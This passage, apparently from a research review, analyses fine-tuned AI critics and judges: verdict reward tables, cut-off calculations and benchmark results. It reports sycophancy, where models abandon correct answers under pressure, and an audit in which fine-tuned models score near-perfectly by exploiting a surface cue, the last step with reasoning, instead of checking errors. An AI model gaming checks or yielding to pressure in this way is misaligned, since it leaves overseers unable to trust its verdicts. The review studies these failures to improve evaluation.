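|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same verdict | 54.3% | 75.7% | 63.4% |
| Imitation of critiques only | 67.6% | 79.4% | 68.7% |
| Retroformer | 68.0% | 77.1% | 70.6% |
| CTRL | 71.4% | 83.4% | 71.7% |
| Two-stage training | 85.2% | 90.4% | 78.1% |

Better verdicts coincided with better revisions. On MATH, the answering model solved 45.7% of the problems alone, 53.9% after feedback from CTRL and 58.4% after feedback from the two-stage critic. The verdict reward mattered in the second stage too. With the 3-billion-parameter critic, verdict accuracy on AQuA rose from 68.2% after the first stage to 69.9% after the full second stage, but fell to 61.6% when the researchers removed the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second stage.

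The tests on unseen datasets are less convincing. In the main test, Xi and colleagues report only the accuracy of the revised answers. The 7-billion-parameter critic raised this from 80.3% to 89.7% on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, but only from 19.4% to 21.4% on TheoremQA, which covers university-level mathematics, science and finance. With two other answering models, the critic's verdict accuracy on TheoremQA was 51.1% and 46.6%, compared with 21% to 24% for the rival critics.

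The improvement looks large because the rival critics did so poorly. Only about 21% to 22% of the original answers were correct, and the rivals scored about what they would have got by accepting every answer. Rejecting every answer would have scored about 78%. The reported totals imply that, in the better of its two cases, the two-stage critic accepted between 35% and 62% of the wrong answers. It was less lenient than its rivals on the new dataset, but still far too lenient for answers that were mostly wrong.

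### Rewarding restraint

An overly strict critic can make answers worse when another model acts on its objections. In *CRITIC-R1*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for a question-answering system that searches for documents and answers from them. Without training, the critic often objected to correct answers and caused harmful edits. On HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several documents, the system was right 48.6% of the time alone and 46.8% after revising its answers with the untrained critic.

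Each training example contains a question, the system's searches and reasoning, its answer, and a reference critique. To produce the reference, a stronger language model that could see the correct answer wrote several critiques, and the majority verdict became the label. The critic had to write its verdict ("correct", "incorrect" or "unsure"), the location of the error, the reason and a suggested fix. The verdict earned these rewards:

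| Critic's verdict | Reward if the label is "correct" | Reward if the label is "incorrect" | Reward if the label is "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts ("correct") | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rejects ("incorrect") | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Abstains ("unsure") | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The penalty for a false rejection is more than three times the penalty for a false acceptance. If the critic thinks an answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is 0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) for accepting it and −p + 0.5(1 − p) for rejecting it. Accepting is better whenever p is above 0.32, so a critic maximising its reward would accept many answers it thinks are probably wrong. Xiao and colleagues also meant to let the critic abstain when it is uncertain, but "unsure" is never the best choice under these verdict rewards. At p = 0.32, for example, accepting and rejecting both have an expected reward of 0.02,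 while "unsure" gets −0.1. After training, the critic wrote "unsure" less often.

The first stage of training used these rewards, along with rewards for the right format and penalties for empty or generic critiques. The second stage added rewards for the location, reason and fix, but only when the verdict matched the label, so a plausible explanation could not make up for a wrong verdict. The following error-detection figures are averages over five datasets, including four that the critic had not trained on:

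| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected answers that were wrong (precision) | 67.5% | 74.0% |
| Wrong answers rejected (recall) | 33.1% | 17.7% |
| Correct answers rejected | 12.9% | 4.6% |

The rewards made the critic more restrained, as intended, but it also missed more than four in five wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy fell from about 60% to 57%. Its precision didn't improve on every dataset, and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it fell slightly, from 73.3% to 71.9%.

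Training removed a larger share of the critic's mistaken objections than of its correct ones. Keeping a random 36% of the original objections would also have cut the false rejection rate to 4.6%, but the critic would have caught only about 12% of the wrong answers instead of 17.7%. Requiring more confidence before objecting might have worked just as well without training, but Xiao and colleagues did not test this.

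For this system, the restraint was worthwhile. The first stage cut harmful edits on HotpotQA from 23.1% to 0.9%, though the answers were only slightly more accurate than with no critic. The second stage taught the critic to give more useful corrections, and accuracy rose to 50.6%. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 51.6% without a critic to 57.5%. This critic would be a poor choice for someone who needed to find most of the wrong answers.

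### Rewarding the right response to criticism

The balance between the two errors also matters for a model that receives criticism. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained the answering model itself to decide whether to keep or change its answer. This is an implicit verdict on its own work. The model first answered a scientific question, then received a prepared message that challenged the answer, asked for a check or expressed agreement. None of the messages revealed the right answer, and the mixture of attitudes meant that the model could not rely on tone. It then answered again, and the reward depended on both answers:

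| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1.0 |
| Correct | Correct | +0.6 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |

The third row punishes sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer under pressure. To see how the rewards affect the decision, let p be the chance that the first answer is correct and g the chance that changing a wrong answer produces a correct one. Changing the answer is worthwhile when

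1.1 × g × (1 − p) > 1.6 × p

With g = 0.5, the model should change its answer only if p is below about 26%. If the reward were 1 for any correct second answer and 0 otherwise, a change would be worthwhile whenever p was below 33%. The small penalty for staying wrong makes a guess more attractive, so increasing it from 0.1 to 0.4 raises the cut-off from 26% to about 30%. In the experiments, a penalty of 0.1 produced more corrections than no penalty, but 0.4 produced fewer corrections and more sycophancy.

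Xu and colleagues tested the approach on chemistry, biomedical and earth-science questions. When they trained a 9-billion-parameter model with a reward for the second answer alone, 3.9% of all answers were corrected, but 3.7% were spoiled, changing from right to wrong. Rewarding the four transitions separately raised corrections to 7.5% and lowered spoiled answers to 3.3%, and adjusting the reward weights reduced the spoiled share to 2.2%. The full system raised accuracy after criticism from 45.4% to 55.6%. Part of that gain came from an additional model that decided the final answer, which increased corrections from 8.1% to 13.5% but spoiled answers from 1.7% to 4.6%.

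### How penalties and training labels move the cut-off

The calculation for the search system's critic works for any reward on verdicts. Let C be the difference in reward between accepting and rejecting a correct answer, and W the difference between rejecting and accepting a wrong one. A critic that maximises its reward accepts an answer when its chance of being correct is above

W / (C + W)

The previous section's invented critic shows what this does to the errors. It put 100 correct and 100 wrong answers into five score groups, in which 12.5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 87.5% of the answers were correct. Suppose that fine-tuning teaches the critic these shares exactly, and that it accepts a group only if the share is above the cut-off. The last two columns show its verdicts on the same kinds of correct and wrong answers under different training conditions:

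| Correct answers in training | Right acceptance | Right rejection | False acceptance | False rejection | Cut-off | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 65% | 15% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −1 | 0.32 | 85% | 35% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.20 | 95% | 65% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.80 | 35% | 5% |
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 95% | 65% |
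| 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 35% | 5% |

The first row uses the verdict reward from Xi and colleagues' first stage, and the second uses Xiao and colleagues' rewards. The last two rows have equal penalties but unbalanced labels. When 80% of the training answers are correct, the share of correct answers in the second-lowest group rises from 25% to 57%, so the critic learns to accept that group. The same happens in the third row, where the labels are balanced but the penalty for a false rejection is 3. With four correct answers for every wrong one, the critic has four times as many chances to lose reward by rejecting a correct answer as by accepting a wrong one, which has the same effect as making C four times as large as W.

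A developer who balances the labels but sets unequal penalties, or sets equal penalties but leaves the labels unbalanced, has therefore still chosen a cut-off. In *Critique to Verify*, for example, verdicts drifted towards "False" because most of the training answers were wrong.

If the critic gives a probability, a user can correct for the training mix afterwards. A critic trained on answers that were 80% correct overstates the odds of correctness fourfold when it judges a set in which half are correct. A score of 0.8 on that set means an even chance that the answer is correct, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 restores the verdicts in the first row. If the critic writes only a one-word verdict, changing the balance of errors may require another round of training.

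## How much better is a critic fine-tuned on the target task?

A critic may score higher after training only because it has become stricter or more lenient, which changing the prompt or threshold can also do. The best evidence comes from testing the same base model on the same answers before and after training, and comparing how often it misses wrong answers and how often it flags correct ones. If both error rates fall, the critic has improved. If one falls and the other rises, whether the critic has improved depends on how the untrained critic would have done with a different threshold, which researchers rarely test.

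### Locating errors in mathematical solutions

In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general 7-billion-parameter model, to identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The training solutions came from PRM800K, a collection with human labels for every step. A 72-billion-parameter model critiqued each step, then critiqued its own critique, and merged the two into one text. Yang and colleagues kept the solutions on which the larger model's second judgements matched the human labels. They fine-tuned the small model on about 4,500 of the resulting critiques, then applied reinforcement learning on 40,700 labelled solutions, with a reward of 1 for the right final judgement and 0 otherwise.

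The table compares the trained critic with the untrained base model and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a general reasoning model of the same size. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of wrong solutions in which the model correctly identified the step with the error, and the second is the percentage of correct solutions it accepted. The last four rows are the parts of ProcessBench, in order of difficulty.

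| Test set | Untrained base model | DeepCritic | General reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR-GSM8K | 33.4 / 86.0 | 66.2 / 92.9 | 67.3 / 92.5 |
| PRM800K | 15.2 / 81.7 | 49.6 / 76.3 | 42.3 / 89.2 |
| GSM8K | 29.0 / 82.4 | 60.9 / 94.3 | 57.0 / 97.4 |
| MATH | 23.2 / 86.0 | 64.3 / 84.2 | 57.7 / 88.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.0 / 86.4 | 52.3 / 72.9 | 43.6 / 79.9 |
| Omni-Math | 15.4 / 80.9 | 48.0 / 71.0 | 33.9 / 75.5 |

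On the two sets of grade-school problems, MR-GSM8K and GSM8K, training raised both the share of errors DeepCritic located and the share of correct solutions it accepted, so the critic's curve improved. On the other four sets, the share of errors located rose by 33 to 41 percentage points, but the share of correct solutions accepted fell by 2 to 14 points.

Random extra objections could not explain those four results. On OlympiadBench, the untrained model would have had to reject about 16% of the solutions it had accepted to become as strict as DeepCritic on correct solutions. Choosing these at random would have located at most another 13% of the errors, for a total of 28%, even if every new objection named the right step, while DeepCritic located 52%. Rejecting the solutions with the lowest confidence might have worked better than choosing at random, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.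 Precision is also unknown, because they count rejections that name the wrong step as misses and do not report the number of such rejections.

DeepCritic's advantage over the general reasoning model is much less certain. On five of the six sets, it located more errors but accepted fewer correct solutions, so it may just have been stricter. When each model took a majority vote over eight critiques, the reasoning model did better on both measures in the two grade-school sets. The harmonic mean of the two measures, averaged over all six sets, was 70.5 for DeepCritic and 69.9 for the reasoning model. General training in reasoning had therefore produced much of the ability that DeepCritic gained from training as a critic.

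Training on the task does not guarantee an advantage either. Yang and colleagues also tested four models trained to give each step a numerical score. The best averaged 59.7 on the same measure, compared with 67.1 for a single critique from DeepCritic. The other three scored between 27.4 and 34.0, below the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's 34.1.

The quality or quantity of the labels also mattered. A second version of DeepCritic, which went through reinforcement learning on 14,200 automatically labelled solutions, averaged 63.5. The automatic labels marked a step as wrong if another model could no longer reach the right answer from it. The version with human labels scored higher on both figures on four of the six sets, but it also had nearly three times as much data.

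The trained critic also gave more useful feedback. Working alone, Qwen2.5-7B solved 74.0% of the problems in MATH500. It solved 72.2% after revising with the untrained critic's comments and 77.2% after revising with DeepCritic's. Success on these benchmarks may not carry over to harder mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) used recent, open-ended problems and solutions from leading models. A 72-billion-parameter step-scoring model scored 37.3 on it, compared with 78.3 on the same task in ProcessBench.

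### Judging whole answers to competition problems

Heimdall, the slower critic in Montgomery and colleagues' timing comparison, gained even more from training. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) started from a general reasoning model and had another model write 16 solutions to each competition problem. A program marked each solution correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the answer key. The critic received a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They left out problems whose solutions were all correct or all wrong, because the critic could learn from them to judge how hard a problem is instead of checking the solution.

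Heimdall's accuracy on solutions to AIME2024 rose from 62.5% to 94.5% with training. It passed OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that scored 80.9%, in fewer than 20 training steps. Shi and Jin picked the best version of the critic by its score on these same problems, so the 94.5% may be slightly too high. On AIME2025, which they did not use for this choice, Heimdall reached about 96% with a majority vote over many critiques, compared with 75.3% for o1-mini. The vote accounts for only a little of that gap, since it added three points on AIME2024.

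Heimdall must have been good at both accepting correct solutions and rejecting wrong ones. About 54% of the AIME2025 solutions were correct, so with 96% accuracy it can have accepted at most 9% of the wrong solutions and rejected at most 7% of the correct ones. It is harder to tell how much its underlying judgement improved, because the starting accuracy of 62.5% does not show which error was more common. Part of the rapid early gain may have come from correcting a bias towards one verdict. Heimdall also learned to write longer critiques, so it used more computation per verdict after training.

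Heimdall's accuracy was about 90% on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which had supplied its training data. But Gemini solved most of the problems, so a critic that accepted everything would also have scored well on Gemini's solutions. Shi and Jin then tested Heimdall on ten proofs, a kind of problem absent from its training data. It accepted both valid proofs and rejected seven of the eight invalid ones. These nine correct verdicts are encouraging, but a critic that rejected every proof would have got eight right.

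In another test, Heimdall judged 8,192 problems with machine-written solutions and confidently rejected nearly half of them. Shi and Jin checked ten of the cases it rejected in all eight attempts and agreed with every rejection. With only ten cases checked, the share of correct rejections could still be as low as about 75%. Shi and Jin did not check how many flawed solutions Heimdall had accepted.

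### Checking an agent's next action

Fine-tuning can turn a small model from a useless critic into a useful one. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do household tasks in a simulator. At each step, the agent's model proposed 16 actions and a critic judged each one five times. The agent then took the action with the largest share of "yes" verdicts. In the main experiment, the agent and the critic both started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model that takes images and text as input.

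The available demonstrations showed only successful behaviour. Singhi and colleagues therefore had o3, a larger OpenAI model, write a failed version of each one, with mistakes such as bringing an apple instead of a banana. The same model labelled each action as correct or incorrect and explained why. The critic's training set had equal numbers of each. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on two benchmarks, LangR and EB-ALFRED:

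| Agent | Benchmark | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, fine-tuned | LangR | 65 | 64 | 71 |
| Qwen 3B, fine-tuned | EB-ALFRED | 44 | 44 | 49 |
| Gemma 4B, fine-tuned | EB-ALFRED | 48 | 48 | 51 |
| Qwen 72B, off the shelf | EB-ALFRED | 30 | not reported | 38 |
| Gemma 27B, off the shelf | EB-ALFRED | 19 | not reported | 23 |
| InternVL 38B, off the shelf | EB-ALFRED | 24 | not reported | 35 |

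The Gemma 4B agent had a critic built from the same Gemma model, while the other agents used the 3-billion-parameter Qwen critic. The untrained critics did not help in any of the three direct comparisons. The trained critics helped on average, but the Qwen agent's success rate fell from 48% to 41% on EB-ALFRED tasks that describe objects by their appearance.

Singhi and colleagues report task success but neither precision nor recall, so the gain may have come only from the critic becoming stricter. Being stricter about every action would not change which one scores highest if the scores were fine-grained, but each score is an average of five yes-or-no verdicts and can take only six values. If the untrained critic approved almost everything, most of the 16 actions would tie, and training could have helped just by making the critic strict enough to separate them. Scoring each action by the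 untrained model's probability of "yes" would have been a useful comparison, because it breaks such ties without any training.

The gains for the three larger agents show that the small critic can help models it was not trained with, but not that a small critic is the best way to improve them. The fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter agent completed 44% of the EB-ALFRED tasks without a critic, more than the 72-billion-parameter model did with one. The critic had probably learned things about these household tasks that the larger model had not, and the same kind of knowledge was more useful in a fine-tuned small agent.

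### A comparison with full precision-recall curves

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, plotted full precision-recall curves for trained critics and prompted judges built from the same four models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The task was to identify the steps in a model's reasoning that mattered to its final answer, and the prompts included the correct answer. The results therefore show how training can change a critic's curve on a related task, but not how well the critic would judge whether answers are correct.

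To find out which steps mattered, Du and colleagues had the answering model continue 50 times from each point in its reasoning, and measured how often it reached its original final answer. They counted a step as mattering if it changed this share by more than 10 percentage points. In one response, a step that raised the possibility of an error in the problem setup did not change the share, but a later step that suggested the error might be in the coordinates of point A raised it from about 52% to 94%. Only 1.8% of the steps in the main test set mattered.

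On responses that ended in a wrong answer, the trained critics had higher precision than the prompted judges at every level of recall. Of the steps the critics ranked highest, 50% to 60% mattered, compared with at most 19% for the judges. On responses that ended in a correct answer, the critics did not clearly beat the judges. On the main test set, at most 10% of the critics' top-ranked steps in these responses mattered.

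The critics may have succeeded on wrong answers partly through a shortcut, because the step that states the final answer is often important in those responses and is easy to recognise. The contrast with correct responses also depends on how Du and colleagues define importance. When they measured each step's effect on the chance of a correct answer, the critics did at least as well on correct responses as on wrong ones, relative to guessing. Under that definition, the best prompted judge overtook the trained critics on one test set once recall passed about 20%.

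### Trained detectors and general judges

A developer often has to choose between a small trained critic and a stronger general model, not between two versions of the same model. Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, compared five detectors of wrong answers in six applications that answer questions from retrieved documents. Three of the detectors, Prometheus 2, Lynx and HHEM, were trained for this kind of work. The other two used OpenAI's general model gpt-4o-mini. One was a plain judge that graded answers from 1 to 5, and the other was TLM, a commercial system that also checks whether repeated answers agree.

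Sardana ranked the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. AUROC covers every threshold, so a detector cannot improve its ranking by being stricter or more lenient, but AUROC does not give precision or recall at any particular threshold.

| Application | Most effective detectors |
|---|---|
| FinQA, calculations from financial reports | TLM and the plain judge |
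| FinanceBench, simpler questions on company filings | TLM and the plain judge |
| DROP, counting and arithmetic from Wikipedia passages | TLM, then the plain judge |
| CovidQA, research on Covid-19 | TLM, then Prometheus and the plain judge |
| PubmedQA, medical abstracts | Prometheus and TLM |
| ELI5, simplified explanations | Prometheus and TLM |

TLM was among the leaders on all six applications, but the code for the comparison is in a repository belonging to Cleanlab, which makes TLM, so that result needs independent confirmation. The plain judge beat all the trained detectors on the three applications that involve figures or calculation, and Prometheus beat the judge on two others. The detectors have different base models, so we can't tell from these rankings what training added to any of them. Lynx was tested on only two of the applications because its training data included the other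 four.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) also found that a simple prompted judge was competitive with trained detectors, whereas earlier work had found it weaker. Their fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 99.6% on false statements that a model had been asked to write, but only 66% to 69% on those that models had made without being asked to. A trained detector may therefore score far higher on errors written on request than it would in use.

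*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model matched or beat frontier models at finding errors in Korean financial conversations, though GPT-4o had planted all the training errors and some of the test errors. A gain in F1 over the untrained model could also be misleading. With errors as the positives, Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning had a precision of 85.0% and a recall of 53.3%, for an F1 of 65.5%. Half of the responses contained an error, so flagging every response would have given a higher F1 of 66.7%.

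### Does the gap remain with current models?

In October 2026, a specialised checker was about level with a leading general model. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, had both judge whether documents supported 495 claims that people had already labelled. The checker, jev-1.13.0, is a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability without writing any text. The general model was GPT-6 Astra. Averaged over 11 datasets, their balanced accuracies were 73.3% and 73.8%, and the difference was well within the margin of error. Their errors were quite different:

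| | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| jev-1.13.0 | 82% | 23% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 14% | $8.93 |

The first column can be calculated from the other counts that Do Rosario and Atef published. The checker accepted about 9 percentage points more of both the supported and the unsupported claims than GPT-6 Astra did. A model with a similar ability to tell them apart but a more lenient threshold would produce the same pattern. The checker gives a probability, so a user could raise its threshold until it accepted only 14% of the unsupported claims, then see whether it still accepted 73% of the supported ones. The comparison also did not use GPT-6 Astra at its best, because the prompt forbade written reasoning and, at the main setting, the model did no hidden reasoning on 407 of the 495 claims.

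General models could still improve a lot on harder material. In Kong and colleagues' test on advanced mathematical proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 94.0% of the valid proofs but rejected only 49.0% of the invalid ones.

Better prompts can achieve some of that improvement without training. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, used a language model to search for prompts that address the weaknesses of smaller critics, and combined several of these prompts. This raised the smaller models' accuracy on competition-level proofs by up to 9.1% and brought Qwen3.5-35B to the level of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A study that compares a trained critic with a carelessly prompted one will therefore overstate what the training achieved.

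## Does a high score after fine-tuning show that the critic checks the answer?

Even a large improvement over a well-prompted model does not show how the trained critic reaches its verdicts. Researchers usually hold back some of the labelled answers, train on the rest, and treat a high score on the held-back answers as evidence that the critic will be reliable on new ones. For that inference to hold, the labels must be right, or the critic will learn the errors in them. There must also be no surface cue that predicts the labels, or the critic could score well just by spotting the cue. Finally, the new answers must resemble the old ones.

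A high score on held-back answers shows that the critic has not simply memorised its training answers, but it doesn't test any of these premises, because both sets usually come from the same process and share its faults. Suppose a team creates wrong answers by having a model insert mistakes, and the edited answers all lose their closing summary. A critic that rejects every answer without a summary would score 100% on the held-back answers but be useless on ordinary ones.

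### A cue that gave away the errors

In an October 2026 audit, *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao examined benchmarks in which a model reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. This task differs from a critic's usual one because there is always an error and the model only has to locate it. But the training and testing are similar, since the model learns from labelled examples and is tested on held-back ones.

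One set contains 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that does household tasks in a text game. Each run has 30 steps and one deliberate error. In one run, the agent has to put a cellphone in a desk but decides to use a CD instead. In another, it declares a book ready to be placed before finding it. A reader can confirm that mistake because an earlier step shows that the book isn't there.

The benchmark's creators produced each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. In the ALFAgent runs, the steps after the error contain no written reasoning, so the faulty step is the last one with any reasoning in 310 of the 311 runs. A program that always picks that step can find 99.7% of the errors without reading the text, whereas off-the-shelf GPT-4.1 found 58.8%.

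Xu and Gao fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, to name the faulty step. They trained each model twice from different random seeds and tested it only on tasks it had not trained on. All four versions scored 99.7% to 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. Xu and Gao then left the error in place and had another model write plausible reasoning for the empty steps after it, so that the reasoning continued to the end of the run.

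| Model | Original runs | Reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, fine-tuned, first seed | 100.0% | 2.3% |
| 1.5B, fine-tuned, second seed | 99.7% | 0.6% |
| 8B, fine-tuned, first seed | 99.7% | 64.0% |
| 8B, fine-tuned, second seed | 99.7% | 68.8% |
| 8B, before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |

The fine-tuned models lost 31 to 99 points, while the untrained ones lost at most 9. The added text may have caused some of the loss by being confusing, but control tests suggest that this effect was small. A simple classifier that had no information about where the reasoning stopped lost only 9 points. Adding a generic sentence to each step after the error lowered the fine-tuned models' scores by 1 to 59 points, but adding it to each step before the error did not lower scores in the two versions that Xu and Gao tested.

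The fine-tuned 8B models still beat GPT-4.1 after the edit, so they had learned to use more than the point where the reasoning stops. They may have learned to check the steps, but another cue in the runs could also explain their remaining accuracy.

### Four tests for surface cues

Xu and Gao propose four tests that need no new labels. The first, input restriction, checks whether a program can predict the label from only part of the input. They trained a classifier that scores each step by its words alone, without the task or the other steps. It found the error in all 311 ALFAgent runs and 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 runs of another agent, smolagents, whose reasoning normally continues to the end. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on either set without comparing one step with another. The wording may still be a valid clue in some cases, because a faulty step could state its mistake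 plainly enough for a careful reader to notice.

Input restriction shows that a cue exists, but not that a model uses it. To find out, a researcher can move the cue, leave the error in place, and see whether the model's answer changes. Xu and Gao call this cue following. Let f(X) be the step that the model names in run X, c(X) the step that the cue points to, and τ(X) the edited run. Among the runs where the model originally named the cue's step and the edit moved the cue, the follow rate is

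F = share of runs in which f(τ(X)) = c(τ(X))

The added reasoning moved the cue to step 30. The fine-tuned models' accuracy fell sharply, and every answer that became wrong named a step after the error, although the models switched to step 30 in at most 8.4% of these runs. A model can depend on a cue without following it exactly, so researchers who measure only the follow rate can miss that dependence. They also need to measure the loss of accuracy.

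Residual accuracy is the model's accuracy on the examples that a cue-only program gets wrong. ALFAgent has too few of these to be useful, since the wording classifier missed none and the rule about reasoning missed one. On AFTraj, a set of 163 failed runs, a wording classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 82 errors. GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 that the classifier missed, a residual accuracy of 57%, so it must have used something besides the classifier's cue. It also missed 46 errors that the classifier found. Both counts matter because comparing overall accuracy gives only the difference between them, which is zero here.

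The remaining test, aggregation, asks whether a comparison survives a change in the mix of examples or in the measure. AFTraj contains 108 planted errors and 55 that agents made on their own:

| Errors found | Wording classifier | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Natural errors | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All errors | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The models tie only because the test mixes natural and planted errors. On natural errors alone, GPT-4.1 leads by 34.5 points. Part of that gap may come from the subject matter, since all the failures in coding tasks were planted. Still, a developer who trains and tests a critic on planted errors could easily choose the wrong model for natural ones.

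The choice of measure can mislead in the same way. Aegis, another benchmark in the audit, tests whether a model can identify the agents at fault in a group conversation. A program that blames every agent gets an F1 of 49.2%, against 50.0% for GPT-4.1. But it identifies exactly the right agents in only 1.5% of conversations, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

### Trained critics without the question

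Xu and Gao fine-tuned models on only one set of runs, with one method of planting errors. A critic that accepts or rejects answers could not use the same cue, but it could learn others, such as an answer's length or polish.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied a form of input restriction to critics trained to score mathematical solutions, removing or replacing parts of what the critic saw. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a critic chose the one it scored highest. The table shows the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks. Without a critic, the answering model solved 64.4%.

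| What the critic saw | Critic with 1.5B parameters | Critic with 7B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 67.4% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| Solution with the wrong question | 65.4% | 64.7% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% | 64.5% |

Removing the question made almost no difference, though the critics added only two or three points even with it. In another test, a much weaker model wrote eight solutions per problem. It solved 24.8% of problems alone, 35.2% with a critic, and 32.2% with a critic that could not see the question. Seeing the question therefore accounted for about three of the ten points gained.

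The critics used the question when they had it, since a wrong question hurt their performance more than no question did. But a solution tends to repeat the figures it needs, so a critic can find many arithmetic mistakes, though not misreadings, without seeing the problem. The wrong answer to the cable problem in the second section overlooks the word "each", but its arithmetic is otherwise correct. A critic that relies mainly on a solution's internal consistency would accept it, and a test set with few misreadings would not reveal this weakness.

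### Do fine-tuned critics transfer to new data?

Before this audit, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) argued in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that fine-tuning turns a judge into a "task-specific classifier" that fits its training data and loses its general abilities. They tested four open judges with 7 or 13 billion parameters, trained mostly to predict quality ratings or preferences from people or GPT models. Each judge came close to GPT-4 or beat it on its own test set.

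Fine-tuned judges did much worse outside their own tests. Prometheus was trained to grade single answers, and on its own test its grades correlated with the labels at 0.86, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. When it had to choose between two answers on JudgeLM's test set, it was right only 24.6% of the time. Grading each answer separately and comparing the grades raised this to 54.2%, compared with 82.4% for JudgeLM itself. On the four parts of LLMBar in which the worse answer is better written, the fine-tuned judges were right 17% to 47% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 was right 64% to 77% of the time.

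Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier about a twentieth the size of the large judges on the same data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test set, almost as high as JudgeLM, and came close to the large judges on two of the other three sets. Its verdicts agreed much more with those of larger models trained on the same data than with GPT-4's.

The LLMBar result is the strongest evidence that the judges relied on polish, because they preferred the wrong answer more often than chance. But the comparison doesn't include their base models, so the preference may have existed before fine-tuning. The small classifier's success shows that a model can pass these tests without the abilities of a large language model, but the large judges may still have used those abilities.

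Some later critics transfer better. *Critique-RL*'s critic kept part of its advantage on unseen datasets, although it remained too lenient. *VERITAS* (2025) compares two critics that rate the quality of image-and-text data, one trained to imitate examples and the other trained by reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same rating. Their ratings correlated with people's at 0.69 and 0.72 respectively on familiar data, and at 0.31 and 0.63 on a new dataset. *CoRPO* (2025) reports that changing the reinforcement-learning objective made coding and mathematics critics work better outside their training subject. Some developers now aim for breadth from the start. For example, *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains "generalist" critics of coding agents' work by rewarding verdicts that match unit-test results.

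The 2024 description therefore fits some training methods better than others and is too strong as a general claim about fine-tuning. Good results on a second dataset rule out cues that exist only in the first, but they don't prove that the critic checks the answer, because a preference for long or polished answers could produce high scores on both.

Transfer can also fail when the subject stays the same and only the answering model changes. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) used three base models and three training methods to train judges to pick the correct one of two answers by the same model. In the mathematics experiments, the weaker answering models solved 17% to 26% of the problems and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers.

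Part of this drop occurs because stronger models' errors are harder to catch, regardless of how the judge was trained. Singh and colleagues isolated the effect of training by comparing judges on the same strong answers. Judges trained on strong answers beat those trained on weak ones by up to 7.6 points. They also did about as well on weak answers as judges trained on those, so retraining on recent answers did little harm to performance on older ones.

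Singh and colleagues also tested the judges on new answers to questions from the training set and on answers to new questions. Nearly all the judges did worse on the new questions. A judge may remember the answer to a question it has seen, so a test set that shares questions with the training set can overstate the judge's ability. The drop was usually smallest for judges trained by imitation, but that method transferred worse in *VERITAS*, so no training method is clearly the safest.

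### Checking against a calculation

A different design removes some of these premises instead of testing them. In *FormaFin*, Hall and Eiers (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to help check financial analyses of loan covenants, which are conditions a borrower must meet, such as a limit on debt relative to earnings. The model translates the covenant into a formula instead of judging the analysis directly. Z3, a program that solves logical and arithmetic formulas exactly, then computes the answer from the borrower's figures. The system accepts another model's answer only if it matches Z3's.

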